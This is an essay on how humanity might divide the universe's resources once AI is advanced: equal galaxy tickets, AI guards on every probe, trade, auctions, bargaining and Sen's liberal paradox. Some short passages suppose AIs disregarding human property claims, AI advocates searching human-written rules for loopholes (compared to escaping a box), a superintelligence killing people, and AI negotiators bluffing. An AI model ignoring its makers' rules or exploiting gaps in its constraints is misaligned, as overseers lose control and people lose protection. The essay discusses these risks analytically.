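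Whether people would sell depends on how well off they already are. The reader who described the tickets doubts that most would, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy them. If buyers could raise $80 trillion, they could offer $10,000 each for eight billion tickets, or $100,000 each for a tenth of them. To someone who lives on $2,000 a year, $10,000 is five years' income, and the Russian example is a fair warning. To an American receiving the plan's 2035 dividend, it is a little over two days' income. Buyers would be richer by then too, but they would need 800 times as much money to offer the American five years' income. People outside America, whose share of the wealth the plan leaves vague, are therefore the most likely to sell too cheaply.

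The critic thinks lifespans are at stake as well as luxuries. Energy eventually limits how long a mind can keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If the physics is right, a person with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand. Whether someone who lives for trillions of years is wronged because another person lives longer is a separate question. The critic would say yes, because the difference comes from how wealth happened to be distributed in one particular decade.

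One remedy in the reply is to ban all transfers, including loans secured on a share and very long leases. The critic points out that people already can't sell themselves into slavery, and that American law stops them from signing away most pension rights. Holders could still mine their share and send the output home. But the ban would stop Ada and Ben from swapping a steep slope for a flat clearing. Allowing swaps between shares of equal size would keep much of the benefit of trade without letting anyone end up with nothing.

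The other remedy is to hand out space gradually. The group's supplement considers distributing 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. The critic would assign everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through some competition or civic process. If matter were spread evenly, the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years away would hold seven times as much as the initial region and the next shell nineteen times as much, so the later rounds would distribute nearly everything. Spacecraft would not have to wait. If one left today at 90% of the speed of light, a message sent 1,000 years later, naming the owner of its destination, would reach it after another 9,000 years.

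*Carving up the future*, an essay, uses history to argue for waiting. Columbus came back from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them, though they had no maps of what they were dividing. The essay recommends agreeing first on what to rule out, such as an immortal sadistic dictator. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also considers delay, together with restrictions on grabbing resources in the meantime. Without those restrictions, if everybody waited except one company, that company would get everything.

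The plan would also reserve 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic expects people to game any such scheme, which seems likely when they could gain a galaxy by doing so.

Holders would be fairly free to use their galaxies as they chose. The scenario has rules against slavery and torture, though according to the supplement, advanced AIs might have to work out exactly what those words cover. The reader who doubted that people would sell also doubted that religious fundamentalists and other fanatics should get large parts of the universe, since they would waste much of its possible value. A defender replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out contest of ideas for the whole future, and that agreements to live and let live have done better than most others. The defender also expected few communities to stay dogmatic for more than a couple of thousand years. Another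 reader pointed out that believers could ask their AIs to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their own loyalty. That is a good objection, because it removes the usual reason for expecting communities to change. The defender suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up.

When someone in the same exchange proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the alternative, the defender was sympathetic but didn't know of a paragraph on CEV that an ordinary clever reader would accept as fair. "Everyone gets an equal ticket" is only five words long, and that brevity is an advantage for a plan that governments have to agree on, even if the rules about selling and torture would take many pages.

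Some doubt that an AI would honor any of these claims. *On owning galaxies* (2026) argues that AIs with goals of their own might respect one another's property, as countries respect treaties, without having any reason to respect ours. It adds that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it happened to find. A reply to the post counters that an AI might follow its makers' specification, in which case property could survive. The post's argument is strongest against investors who expect their present holdings to entitle them to galaxies, and weaker against equal tickets, since an AI that cared about people might well hand those out itself.

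### A guard on every spacecraft

Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so one Sysop could manage the Solar System. It couldn't manage many galaxies, because if someone seized a distant one, those in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes putting the enforcer everywhere in advance. *AI 2040*'s space supplement mentions the idea in passing. The name comes from the night-watchman state, another term for Nozick's minimal state.

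Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI, which would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony the probe founds. The AI would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they liked. Forethought leaves open who should own what, so the AI could protect either equal shares or a few huge holdings.

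The guards could also enforce promises between people too far apart to check on each other promptly. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl would find out only 2 million years later, after keeping his side of the bargain the whole time. With a guard at each end to enforce the contract, both could safely agree. Each would get something he wants inside the other's share, without any matter passing between them. Forethought also suggests that the guards might be able to collect taxes for goods that benefit everyone, which Nozick's state couldn't do.

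Forethought acknowledges that if all the guards are identical, one bug affects every colony, while using different guards creates more chances for one to be faulty. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. A single design then carries a 1% chance of losing everything, while a hundred independent designs carry a 63% chance that at least one is flawed. So varied designs are safer only if a faulty guard endangers nobody outside its own colony. If a colony could destroy the universe, a single very well tested design looks better.

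The guards would probably also have to watch every large industrial facility in every star system. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with this power, and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests the guards might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but nothing would then stop a cruel ruler from tormenting his own subjects.

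Most of these proposals give people resources to use or protect resources they already have, but the citizen's dividend gives them only income. Yampolskiy's universes are in between, because each person benefits from some computing power while an AI controls the machines. A ticket to a galaxy gives its holder a resource, which they can sell for money.

| Proposal | What each holder gets | Who receives it | Who guards the boundaries | What holders may do | What may pass between holders |
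| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sysop Scenario | Equal part of the Solar System, or a life on Earth | Everyone alive at the time | One AI beneath everything | Anything that doesn't harm or coerce others | A minimum amount to each new person; no rule on sales |
| Individual Simulated Universes | A simulated world; no rule on computing power | Each person | An AI that runs the physical world | Anything inside the simulation | Visits, and shared worlds by agreement |
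| *AI 2040* tickets | Claim on about one ten-billionth of reachable resources | Everyone | Perhaps an AI on each probe | Anything except slavery and torture | The claim itself, perhaps after a waiting period |
| Unsellable shares | A permanent claim on space resources | Everyone | No rule | Use the share, but never sell or lease it away | What the share produces |
| Nightwatchman | Protection for whatever share the holder has | Colonists in every star system | An AI on each probe | Anything except seizing others' resources, causing vast suffering or endangering the universe | Enforceable contracts, perhaps taxes |
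| *AI 2040* citizen's dividend | Yearly income tied to computing power | Americans; other countries get some share of the wealth | Governments | Spend it | Whatever money can buy |

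## What dividing resources avoids, and when everyone gains from it

Many people who want to divide the universe argue that, however hard it is to merge everyone's values, a powerful AI could always cut the universe into equal parts, use each part as one person wishes, and allow trade between the parts. They don't have to show that this is the best possible arrangement. Participants in online discussions about AI have made the argument since at least 2010. A 2021 version gives each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants.

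If such a division is possible, aggregation must do at least as well for each person, because nobody should accept a way of merging values that leaves them worse off than their own share would. Voting can fail this test. If the owners of the valley voted and the town won, Ada would get nothing she wanted, whereas a third of the valley would have given her some trees.

The argument needs four premises:

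1. Each share is large enough to give its holder most of what they want.
2. An AI can learn what each holder wants, or holders can direct their shares themselves.
3. Holders care mainly about what happens in their own share.
4. The boundaries between shares hold.

The size of the shares is the least worrying of these. By Bostrom's estimate, an equal share of the cosmic endowment could support about 10^48 lives, so Ada could have her wolves, though not Venice, because there is only one. Someone who values resources in proportion to their amount would get only an eight-billionth of the value of having everything, but that is worth as much to them as a one-in-eight-billion chance of winning the universe in a lottery. People who want less than a share holds do far better with the share than with the lottery. Only someone whose project is worthless unless it uses more than a share would prefer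 the lottery.

Aggregation also requires an AI to learn what each person wants, and then to weigh those wants against one another, so division requires strictly less. Some participants in the 2021 discussion doubted that there is much to learn. They thought most people's moral beliefs are ways of competing for their group's approval, so an AI that acts on what Carla professes may be acting on what her neighbours reward. The proponent of private utopias replied that people's real values are largely inborn and that what they profess is mostly strategy. If so, an AI that took people at their word would build them the wrong worlds. This is a serious problem, but merging everyone's values wouldn't solve it.

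It is much less clear that holders care mainly about their own shares. An early objection was that an altruist might be worse off after an equal division than today, if selfish people are common enough. Today she can persuade her neighbours and benefits from taxes and laws that serve her cause. After the division she controls one share, and the other holders may ignore her. People who want others to do badly could also lose out.

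Even when people care only mildly about the rest of the world, division on its own can leave everyone much worse off than cooperation would. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They care more about selfish goods than about moral public goods, which are things people value whoever provides them, such as the existence of happy lives. Suppose each owner gets 1,000 points from a galaxy spent on themselves and 1 point from any galaxy spent on the common cause. Acting alone, each spends their galaxy on themselves and gets 1,000 points. If they all spent their galaxies on the common cause, each would get a million. Division on its own would give each person a thousandth of that, so the bound it sets can be very low.

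The proponent of private utopias thinks that most people care little about what happens far away from them, even if they say otherwise. This is a guess about human psychology, and the argument works only for people who fit that description.

The boundaries might also fail. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggested separate utopias that reflect each person's extrapolated wishes, with baseline rules against unwanted torture and against using a utopia as a weapon. One reader, Thomas Cederborg, asked what would happen if an AI enforced these rules perfectly. Each person would have an AI advocate, including people who want to hurt somebody. The people they want to hurt would be protected only by rules written by humans, while an AI cleverer than those humans searched for gaps. He compared this to locking an AI in a box, and argued that people who need the AI to stay inside shouldn't build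 one that wants to leave.

Roko answered that AIs could help to negotiate the rules, and that an advocate needn't know that a particular person exists. Neither answer guarantees that the rules have no gaps. But Cederborg's objection applies mainly to designs with billions of separate advocates. Under a single Sysop that serves everyone, no AI would work for someone who wants to do harm, although that person could still look for gaps themselves.

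### What an equal split doesn't need to know

Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 10 near units, such as land on Earth, and 1,000 far units, such as planets in distant galaxies. Ada is attached to home, so she gets 10 points from each near unit and 0.01 from each far one. Ben doesn't care where his units are, so he gets 1 point from each.

If they split each kind equally, each gets 5 near units and 500 far ones. Ada gets 50 points from the near units and 5 from the far ones, for a total of 55, while Ben's total is 505.

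Each person's points show only how that person compares one bundle with another, so Ben's 505 points and Ada's 55 don't show that he has done nine times better. Ada might have a blissful life at 55 points, while Ben might be only mildly content at 505. An AI could split resources equally without comparing how well off the two are, but it would have to make that comparison to add up their points.

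Such an AI would also give people a reason to lie. If both report honestly, it maximizes the total by giving Ada all the near units and Ben all the far ones, which is a very good result. But Ada could multiply all her scores by 1,000, claiming 10,000 points for each near unit and 10 for each far one, and the AI would give her everything. By her true scores, she would get 110 points, only 10 more than if she had been honest, and Ben would get none.

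The AI could instead give everyone the same total number of points to spread over the options, but that assumes everyone cares equally in total, which is again a comparison between people. An equal split doesn't depend on what anyone reports, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. But it leaves Ada with 500 far units that she barely wants.

### Trading near for far

Ada offers Ben her 500 far units for his 5 near ones. She gives up 5 points and gets 50, and he gives up 5 points and gets 500.

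| | Ada holds | Ben holds | Ada's points | Ben's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | 5 near, 500 far | 5 near, 500 far | 55 | 505 |
| After the trade | 10 near | 1,000 far | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI adds up points and Ada exaggerates | Everything | Nothing | 110 | 0 |

After the trade, neither envies the other, because Ben's far units would be worth only 10 points to Ada, and her near units only 10 to him. The trade is a Pareto improvement on the equal split, and finding it doesn't require comparing Ada's points with Ben's. Economists call such benefits gains from trade. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the idea to power struggles between groups with different values, such as deep ecologists and animal welfarists.

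William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe dividing resources on a cosmic scale in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Most people might want a pleasant and fairly familiar world, while a minority wants the greatest possible total of well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. They add that trade could also be worthwhile if some people want resources sooner than others, or are more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

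People who want the same thing gain much less from trade. If Ada also valued every unit at 1 point, any swap that helped her would hurt Ben. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Each might have more to gain by trading with an environmentalist than with the other. Two groups can sometimes still gain by finding something that satisfies both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But if each side wants as much as possible of one very specific thing, a mixture is unlikely to be much better for either than keeping its own resources.

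### Deciding what counts as equal

An equal split does need a measure of equal resources. This was easy for Ada and Ben because they could receive identical bundles, and nobody envies a bundle identical to their own. It is harder when the resources don't come in matching pieces. Suppose the AI only makes sure that each of them holds 505 units. It could give Ada 505 far units, and Ben all 10 near units plus 495 far ones. To Ada, her own bundle would be worth 5.05 points and Ben's would be worth 104.95. The Sysop Scenario's rule that a tonne of Earth equals a tonne of Jupiter has the same fault.

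Mathematicians study such problems as ways of cutting a cake. A division is *proportional* if each person thinks their piece is worth at least an equal share of the whole. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's piece. If Ada, Ben and Carla divide a cake, and Carla thinks her piece is worth a third of the whole, Ben's a half and Ada's a sixth, then Carla has a proportional share but still envies Ben.

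Avoiding envy is much harder in a large group. If a million people each compared their piece with everyone else's, they would make almost a trillion comparisons. *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a cake for a million people, and argues that a mediator's task may take too much work to be practical even when the mediator doesn't have to give people a reason to be honest.

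The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed in 1981 that prices could serve as the measure. He imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who agree to divide everything on it equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake, and uses them to bid for the island's goods in an auction. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to bid again. The result has to pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's purchases to their own.

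If Ada and Ben get 1,000 shells each, the auctioneer might start by charging 1 shell for any unit. Ada would want 1,000 near units, but there are only 10, so the auctioneer raises their price to 100 shells, at which she can afford exactly 10. Ben spends his shells on the 1,000 far units at 1 shell each, and everything has sold. This is the same outcome as their trade, and the prices also set the exchange rate at 100 far units per near unit.

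The economist Hal Varian showed in 1974 why this works more generally. Suppose everyone has the same income and buys what they like best at the same prices, and the prices are such that everything sells. Nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have afforded anyone else's bundle and chose their own. No further trade can help one person without hurting another, because anything Ada would prefer to her purchases costs more than she has. If a swap left both her and Ben better off, their new bundles would together cost more than their combined incomes. That is impossible, because they would only be exchanging things they had already bought.

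Varian's argument depends on people caring only about what they get themselves. If Ada minds what Ben does with his far units, she may be unhappy with the result even though she envies nobody.

The auction also lets Ben gain by lying, which the equal split didn't. Suppose he claims that a near unit is worth 200 far ones to him. The price of a near unit rises to 200 far units, and Ada can afford only 7.5 of them. Ben gets the other 2.5 and all the far units. He gains 2.5 points and she loses 25. With eight billion bidders, one person's lie would hardly move the price, though a large group could still move it by agreeing to lie.

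Dworkin didn't think equal purses were always enough. Someone with a severe disability may need far more than other people to live as well, so he added an imaginary insurance market, in which people decide how much cover they would buy if they didn't know who would be disabled. The payouts would be higher for those with greater needs. But he thought someone who needs expensive wine to be happy should get no more than anyone else. Dividing equally therefore still involves a moral judgement about which differences between people deserve compensation, even if nobody has to measure happiness.

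### Equal shares as the fallback in a bargain

When people bargain, the result depends on what each will have if they don't agree. If Ben owns everything until they reach a deal, Ada has nothing to offer him and ends up with nothing. If each will keep an equal share when they don't agree, Ada can refuse any deal worth less than 55 points to her, and Ben can refuse any worth less than 505 to him.

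Starting from there, they can merge their wishes without comparing their welfare. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. In the trade, Ada gains 45 and Ben gains 495, so the product is 22,275. If Ada also got 100 far units, she would gain 46 and he would gain 395, and the product would fall to 18,170. No other division of these units gives a larger product than the trade. If Ada multiplies her scores by 1,000, every product grows by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change.

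This combines the two approaches. Division fixes what each person can insist on, and the bargain can lead to anything that everyone likes better, including pooling all the shares again. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that a divided humanity can't choose to merge. Holders can merge, but only if all of them agree. If a plan needs eight billion signatures, each person can threaten not to sign unless the others give them something in return.

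Other fallbacks protect people less well. The proponent of private utopias started with one in which everybody dies, reasoning that people who fail to agree on a safe AI may end up with a deadly one. That guarantees each person only something no worse than death, and someone millions of people hate might get little more. In another scheme, the fallback is a lottery that lets one random person decide everything. Cederborg criticises that scheme for giving a strong advantage to people who want to see others hurt.

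Equal shares are a much better guarantee, though they make bluffing less risky. If Ada and Ben use AI negotiators, each negotiator may insist that its client would refuse a good offer. The less a breakdown hurts their clients, the more willing the negotiators will be to risk one. But if talks break down here, Ada loses 45 points and Ben loses 495, whereas the same bluff could kill them both if the fallback were death.

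Threats are harder to deal with. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a lot of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would be better without Alice. An equal share of resources puts him in a position to refuse, but he is safe from the threat only if the enforcer forbids Alice from carrying it out.

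### Why rivals might agree to share

Equal shares are useful as a fallback only if the powerful accept them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a reason they might in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that AI could expand the world's productive capacity so much that trying to take everything would be a bad gamble, even for someone who cares only about their own side.

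Suppose two rivals each have half of the world's resources, and the total is about to grow by 50%. If one rival takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold instead, the rival left with 10% has 200 times what it started with. Drexler assumes for illustration that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. Splitting the larger total equally gives each rival about ten doublings, while taking 90% of it gives one rival not quite eleven.

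The extra gain from taking 90% is 0.85 of a doubling whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold, but the taker puts more at risk when the total grows more. The table assumes that a failed attempt leaves the taker with only what it has now.

| Growth in the total | What the rival values | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Chance of success that makes it worth trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
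| 50% | Each doubling equally | 0.58 | 1.43 | Above 41% |
| Thousandfold | Each doubling equally | 9.97 | 10.81 | Above 92% |
| 50% | Each unit equally | 0.25 | 0.85 | Above 29% |
| Thousandfold | Each unit equally | 499.5 | 899.5 | Above 56% |

If a failed attempt would lead to a war that leaves the taker worse off than now, the taker needs even better odds for the attempt to be worthwhile. So Drexler's argument works well for rivals with ordinary appetites, but much less well for a rival that wants as many galaxies as possible, since it would accept a 60% chance of winning.

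In his later article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler notes that most people would be far keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although his model assumes the two doublings are worth the same. This strengthens his case, because the last doubling then matters even less than the table suggests.

He also points out that rivals have to foresee the whole expansion and decide about it in one step. If the same thousandfold growth arrives as ten separate doublings, and the rivals decide afresh each time, trying to take 90% is worthwhile at every step for anyone with more than a 54% chance of success. Even AI-driven growth might well arrive that way. In his talk, Drexler urged people outside government to draft agreements before the expansion starts, so that officials could take them up once their usual policies stopped making sense.

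The argument does not show that shares should be equal. A weaker rival offered 10% would gain 7.6 doublings, and holding out for half would make sense only if the chance of getting half were better than 77%, so the rival would probably settle. Drexler accepts such results, and describes a future where the billionaires are still on top and build starships, while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. The article adds that some desires are easy to satisfy, and that wealth can't give everyone higher status than everyone else. It calls the desire for power over other people problematic, because more resources don't remove it.

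### How much of the universe division would waste

Many people expect to need few resources to satisfy their own desires. One participant in a discussion of CEV thought that his selfish wishes would be satisfied almost immediately, and that he would gladly leave the rest of the cosmic endowment for the welfare of other minds. If most people are like him, an equal division loses very little, since each person needs only a small fraction of their share to live as they please.

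People would still have to do something with the rest of their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very rich people may turn to the preferences that are hardest to satisfy, which could be selfish. For example, someone who owns a galaxy may stop caring about better food and start caring about how many copies of themselves exist.

Utilitarians, who judge a future by the total well-being it contains, find the prospect of private utopias disappointing. A critic in the 2021 discussion guessed that they would fall about midway between a universe that an AI has filled with paperclips and the best possible universe, on a scale where each step multiplies the value by ten. If the paperclip universe were worth 1 and the best universe 10^40, private utopias would be worth 10^20, vastly more than the paperclips but only one part in 10^20 of what was possible.

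The proponent of private utopias replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian, and that a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill us all and use our atoms for happier minds. These are good reasons for most people to prefer private utopias, but they don't show that the utilitarian is wrong about the waste. The critic was unsure of his values rather than a committed utilitarian, and he wanted a future that wouldn't be a huge disappointment if he later concluded that something like utilitarianism was right.

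The better reply is that utilitarians would also have shares and could trade them. Suppose Ben is a utilitarian and his points measure total well-being. The equal split gives him 505 of a possible 1,010 points, and the trade raises this to 1,000. Only the 10 near units go to something he considers a waste, and he gave them up willingly. The critic's guess assumes that people use their own shares without trading.

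Ben does so well because Ada hardly wants the far units, but other holders may want them as much as he does. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up perhaps 1 in 100 of the people whose wants keep growing in proportion to their resources. If those people divided the far galaxies equally and had little to gain from trading with one another, altruists would end up with about 1% of them. That is still far more than one part in 10^20, although the altruists would have to agree on what to do with the galaxies.

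Majority rule might serve people worse than dividing resources, because a majority could ban things it has no use for but a minority values highly. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments about agreement and trade, he now puts it at 5–10%.

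## Preferences about what other people do with their shares

Ada has her wood and Carla has her town, but Ada still hates that trees are being felled on Carla's land. Varian's result about the auction and the argument for private utopias both assume that few people have preferences like Ada's, or that those preferences are weak.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, studied what happens without that assumption. He began by complaining that majority voting is illiberal. He thought that if you want pink walls and everything else in society stays the same, you should have them even if most people would prefer your walls white. You should also be free to sleep on your back or your belly, whatever the majority prefers. He proved that even a very weak form of this idea conflicts with the Pareto principle.

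### Sen's theorem

Sen considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of the possible outcomes into a social ranking without cycles. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, list the conditions he placed on such a rule:

1. Unrestricted domain. The rule has to work whatever rankings people have, as long as each person's ranking is complete and consistent.
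2. The weak Pareto principle. If everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, the first ranks above the second socially.
3. Minimal liberalism. At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes, which means that the social ranking of that pair always follows theirs.

The pair is meant to differ only in something private, such as the colour of a person's walls, though the proof doesn't depend on this. Sen proved that no rule meets all three conditions.

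His example has one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the subject of a British obscenity trial in 1960, and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. According to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd hopes the book will corrupt Prude into liking pornography, and Prude thinks it is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

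The cycle takes three steps:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers that nobody does, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

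Whatever society picks, another option ranks above it. If nobody reads the book, Lewd has a right to read it. If Lewd reads it, both of them would prefer that Prude did. If Prude reads it, someone is forcing him to.

This proves the theorem whenever the two private pairs have one outcome in common, as they do here. Suppose instead that they have none in common, and Ada decides between outcomes *a* and *b* while Ben decides between *c* and *d*. Let Ada rank them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and let Ben rank them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Then *a* beats *b* because Ada decides that pair, *b* beats *c* because both prefer it, *c* beats *d* because Ben decides that pair, and *d* beats *a* because both prefer it. If Ada and Ben have the same private pair, disagreeing about it is enough to produce a contradiction. The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, and no rule works for these.

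Other writers have found the same conflict under different assumptions. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* derives a version of it for the republican idea of freedom, which says a person is free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Mapping Ignorance describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can return even if people understand and describe the same events differently.

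### The same conflict between two shares

A single copy of a book is an odd model for private choices. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) point out in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that when either man could read the only copy, they can't decide separately whether to read it, so somebody has to allocate it. Division seems to solve this, because each holder can decide separately whether to have the good.

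Suppose holders P and L each decide whether to have a gambling hall in their own share. P thinks gambling ruins people. She would most like no halls, but if there must be one, she would rather it were in her share, because she would run it strictly and few people would go. L loves gambling and would most like a hall in both shares. If there can be only one, he would rather P had it, because he thinks her people need some fun more than his do. The numbers below give only the order of their preferences, from 3 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst.

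| | L has no hall | L has a hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P has no hall | P 3, L 0 | P 1, L 1 |
| P has a hall | P 2, L 2 | P 0, L 3 |

P does better without a hall whatever L does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. For the same reason, L does better with one whatever P does. So the only hall is in L's share, and each gets 1. If the hall were in P's share, each would get 2. Saari and Petron credit Ben Fine with noticing in 1975 that Sen's example has the form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by ignoring the other's interests, though both would do better if neither did.

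P and L have each done as they liked at home. Nobody has crossed a boundary, so the enforcer has nothing to put right. But both would have preferred another outcome that they could have had. So when holders care enough about each other's shares, protecting each person's choices through division can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

P and L have to be very nosy for this to happen. She minds a hall in his share more than one in her own, and he wants one in her share more than in his own. In a large population, much milder feelings are enough. Suppose 1,001 holders each gain 100 points from having a gambling hall and lose 1 point for every hall in somebody else's share. Each does better by building, so they all build, and each ends up 900 points worse off than if nobody had. With only 51 holders, each would still be 50 points ahead. With eight billion,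 each might need to mind only slightly for everyone to end up worse off. This is the reverse of the case of the million galaxy owners, who would all gain by spending on a common cause.

It therefore matters how common such preferences are, but the long debate about Sen's theorem has produced far more proofs than measurements. Econlib regards nosiness as far from exceptional in a free society, which is a plausible opinion but unsupported by figures. A survey on whether people disapprove of gambling wouldn't settle the matter either, because people can disapprove without giving anything up. It would be more useful to measure how much of their own share they would give up to stop someone else gambling in a distant galaxy. Many who disapprove would probably give up nothing.

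### Rights as permitted actions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to treat people's rights as determining how society ranks two outcomes. On Nozick's view, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and any collective ranking applies only to what is left. Once P has decided about her share and L about his, there is nothing left to rank, so there is no cycle.

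Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) supported this view with an example about shirts, which Pattanaik and Xu retell. Say that Ben and Carla each have a white shirt and a blue one, and that they rank the four possible results as follows:

| | Ben's ranking | Carla's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Both white | Ben white, Carla blue |
| Second | Both blue | Ben blue, Carla white |
| Third | Ben white, Carla blue | Both white |
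| Worst | Ben blue, Carla white | Both blue |

Ben and Carla dress at the same time, neither knowing what the other wants, and each avoids the shirt that could lead to their worst result. So both wear white. But Carla would rather wear blue when Ben wears white, and those two results differ only in her shirt. By Sen's definition, society has violated her right to choose her shirt, which can't be correct because she chose it herself.

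Pattanaik and Xu find that a weaker definition fits the example better. Under it, a person's preference has to prevail only when the two outcomes are the only ones available, for instance if Ben owns nothing but a white shirt and Carla knows it. This definition would protect holders of shares very little, because the others nearly always have choices to make too.

The shirts example also shows that rights can form a cycle without the Pareto principle, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard found in 1974. If Ben and Carla can see each other and change as often as they like, Carla changes out of white because Ben is in white, Ben changes to match her, she changes back, and he follows. On Nozick's view this threatens nobody's rights, but it takes up their time. Holders who each want the tallest tower in the galaxy could similarly spend much of their shares trying to outbuild each other.

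Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, also argued that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. He rejected Sen's later defence that a person's freedom includes getting what they would have chosen, even if someone else does the choosing. Sen's critics seem to be right about ordinary decisions about shirts, but his view is much more relevant if an AI runs a share for its holder, as it would in Yampolskiy's simulated universes. The holder may never take any of the actions that Nozick's rights protect, so we can only ask whether the result is what they would have chosen.

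Treating rights as permitted actions removes the logical contradiction, but it doesn't help P and L. Their table already describes a set of permitted actions, and they still end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2. Nozick could answer that people's rights are still rights even if they regret how they use them.

Pattanaik and Xu also argue that some rights can't be described without mentioning motives. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Similarly, a holder is presumably free to stop trading with P, but it is harder to say whether they may do so to punish her for building a temple in her own share. An enforcer that looked only at actions couldn't tell the two cases apart.

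### Giving up rights, or losing them

Gibbard also proposed solving this by letting people give up their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes these as alienable rights over the outcomes assigned to each person. Roughly, a person's right lapses when using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome that person likes no better than the one they were trying to avoid.

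In Gibbard's example, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge. Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If he stays single, she will marry the judge, the outcome he likes least, so he waives his right to stay single.

P and L both do well from this. If P insists on having no hall, L will open one, and she would rather have the only hall herself. If L insists on opening a hall alongside P's, she will close hers, and he would rather she had the only one. So both waive their rights and the hall goes to P, which gives each of them 2 points.

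A sensible Edwin might well propose to Angelina, but it would be another matter for an enforcer to marry them because a sensible Edwin would have proposed. Similarly, if Gibbard's rule were applied automatically, it would put a gambling hall in P's share without asking her. The rule would also reward lying. Suppose L wants P to have a hall but doesn't want one himself. If he is honest, there will be no halls, which is P's favourite outcome. But if he claims to love gambling, P's right lapses and she gets a hall, as he wanted. So it is much safer to let P and L make an actual agreement.

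Some critics went further and made rights depend on whether anyone else objects. The economists Hillinger and Lapham held that there is no general presumption in favour of individual choice when it affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that this kind of liberalism never conflicts with the Pareto principle because it demands nothing beyond it. It would defend the freedom to read a book or wear a dress only as long as nobody minded, and he called it an "empty box". A share on those terms would be worth very little, since among eight billion holders somebody would object to almost any use of it.

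Saari and Petron propose a less drastic version, which withdraws a person's right to decide only when the choice causes someone else a "strong negative externality". An externality is strong if the person harmed ranks at least one other option between the two in question. They prove that a rule limited in this way never produces a cycle, and that in every cycle of Sen's kind each person suffers at least one strong externality. They interpret Sen's cycles as describing a dysfunctional society in which everyone's choices hurt everyone else. They compare their rule to laws against noise, which the authorities enforce only if a neighbour cares enough to complain.

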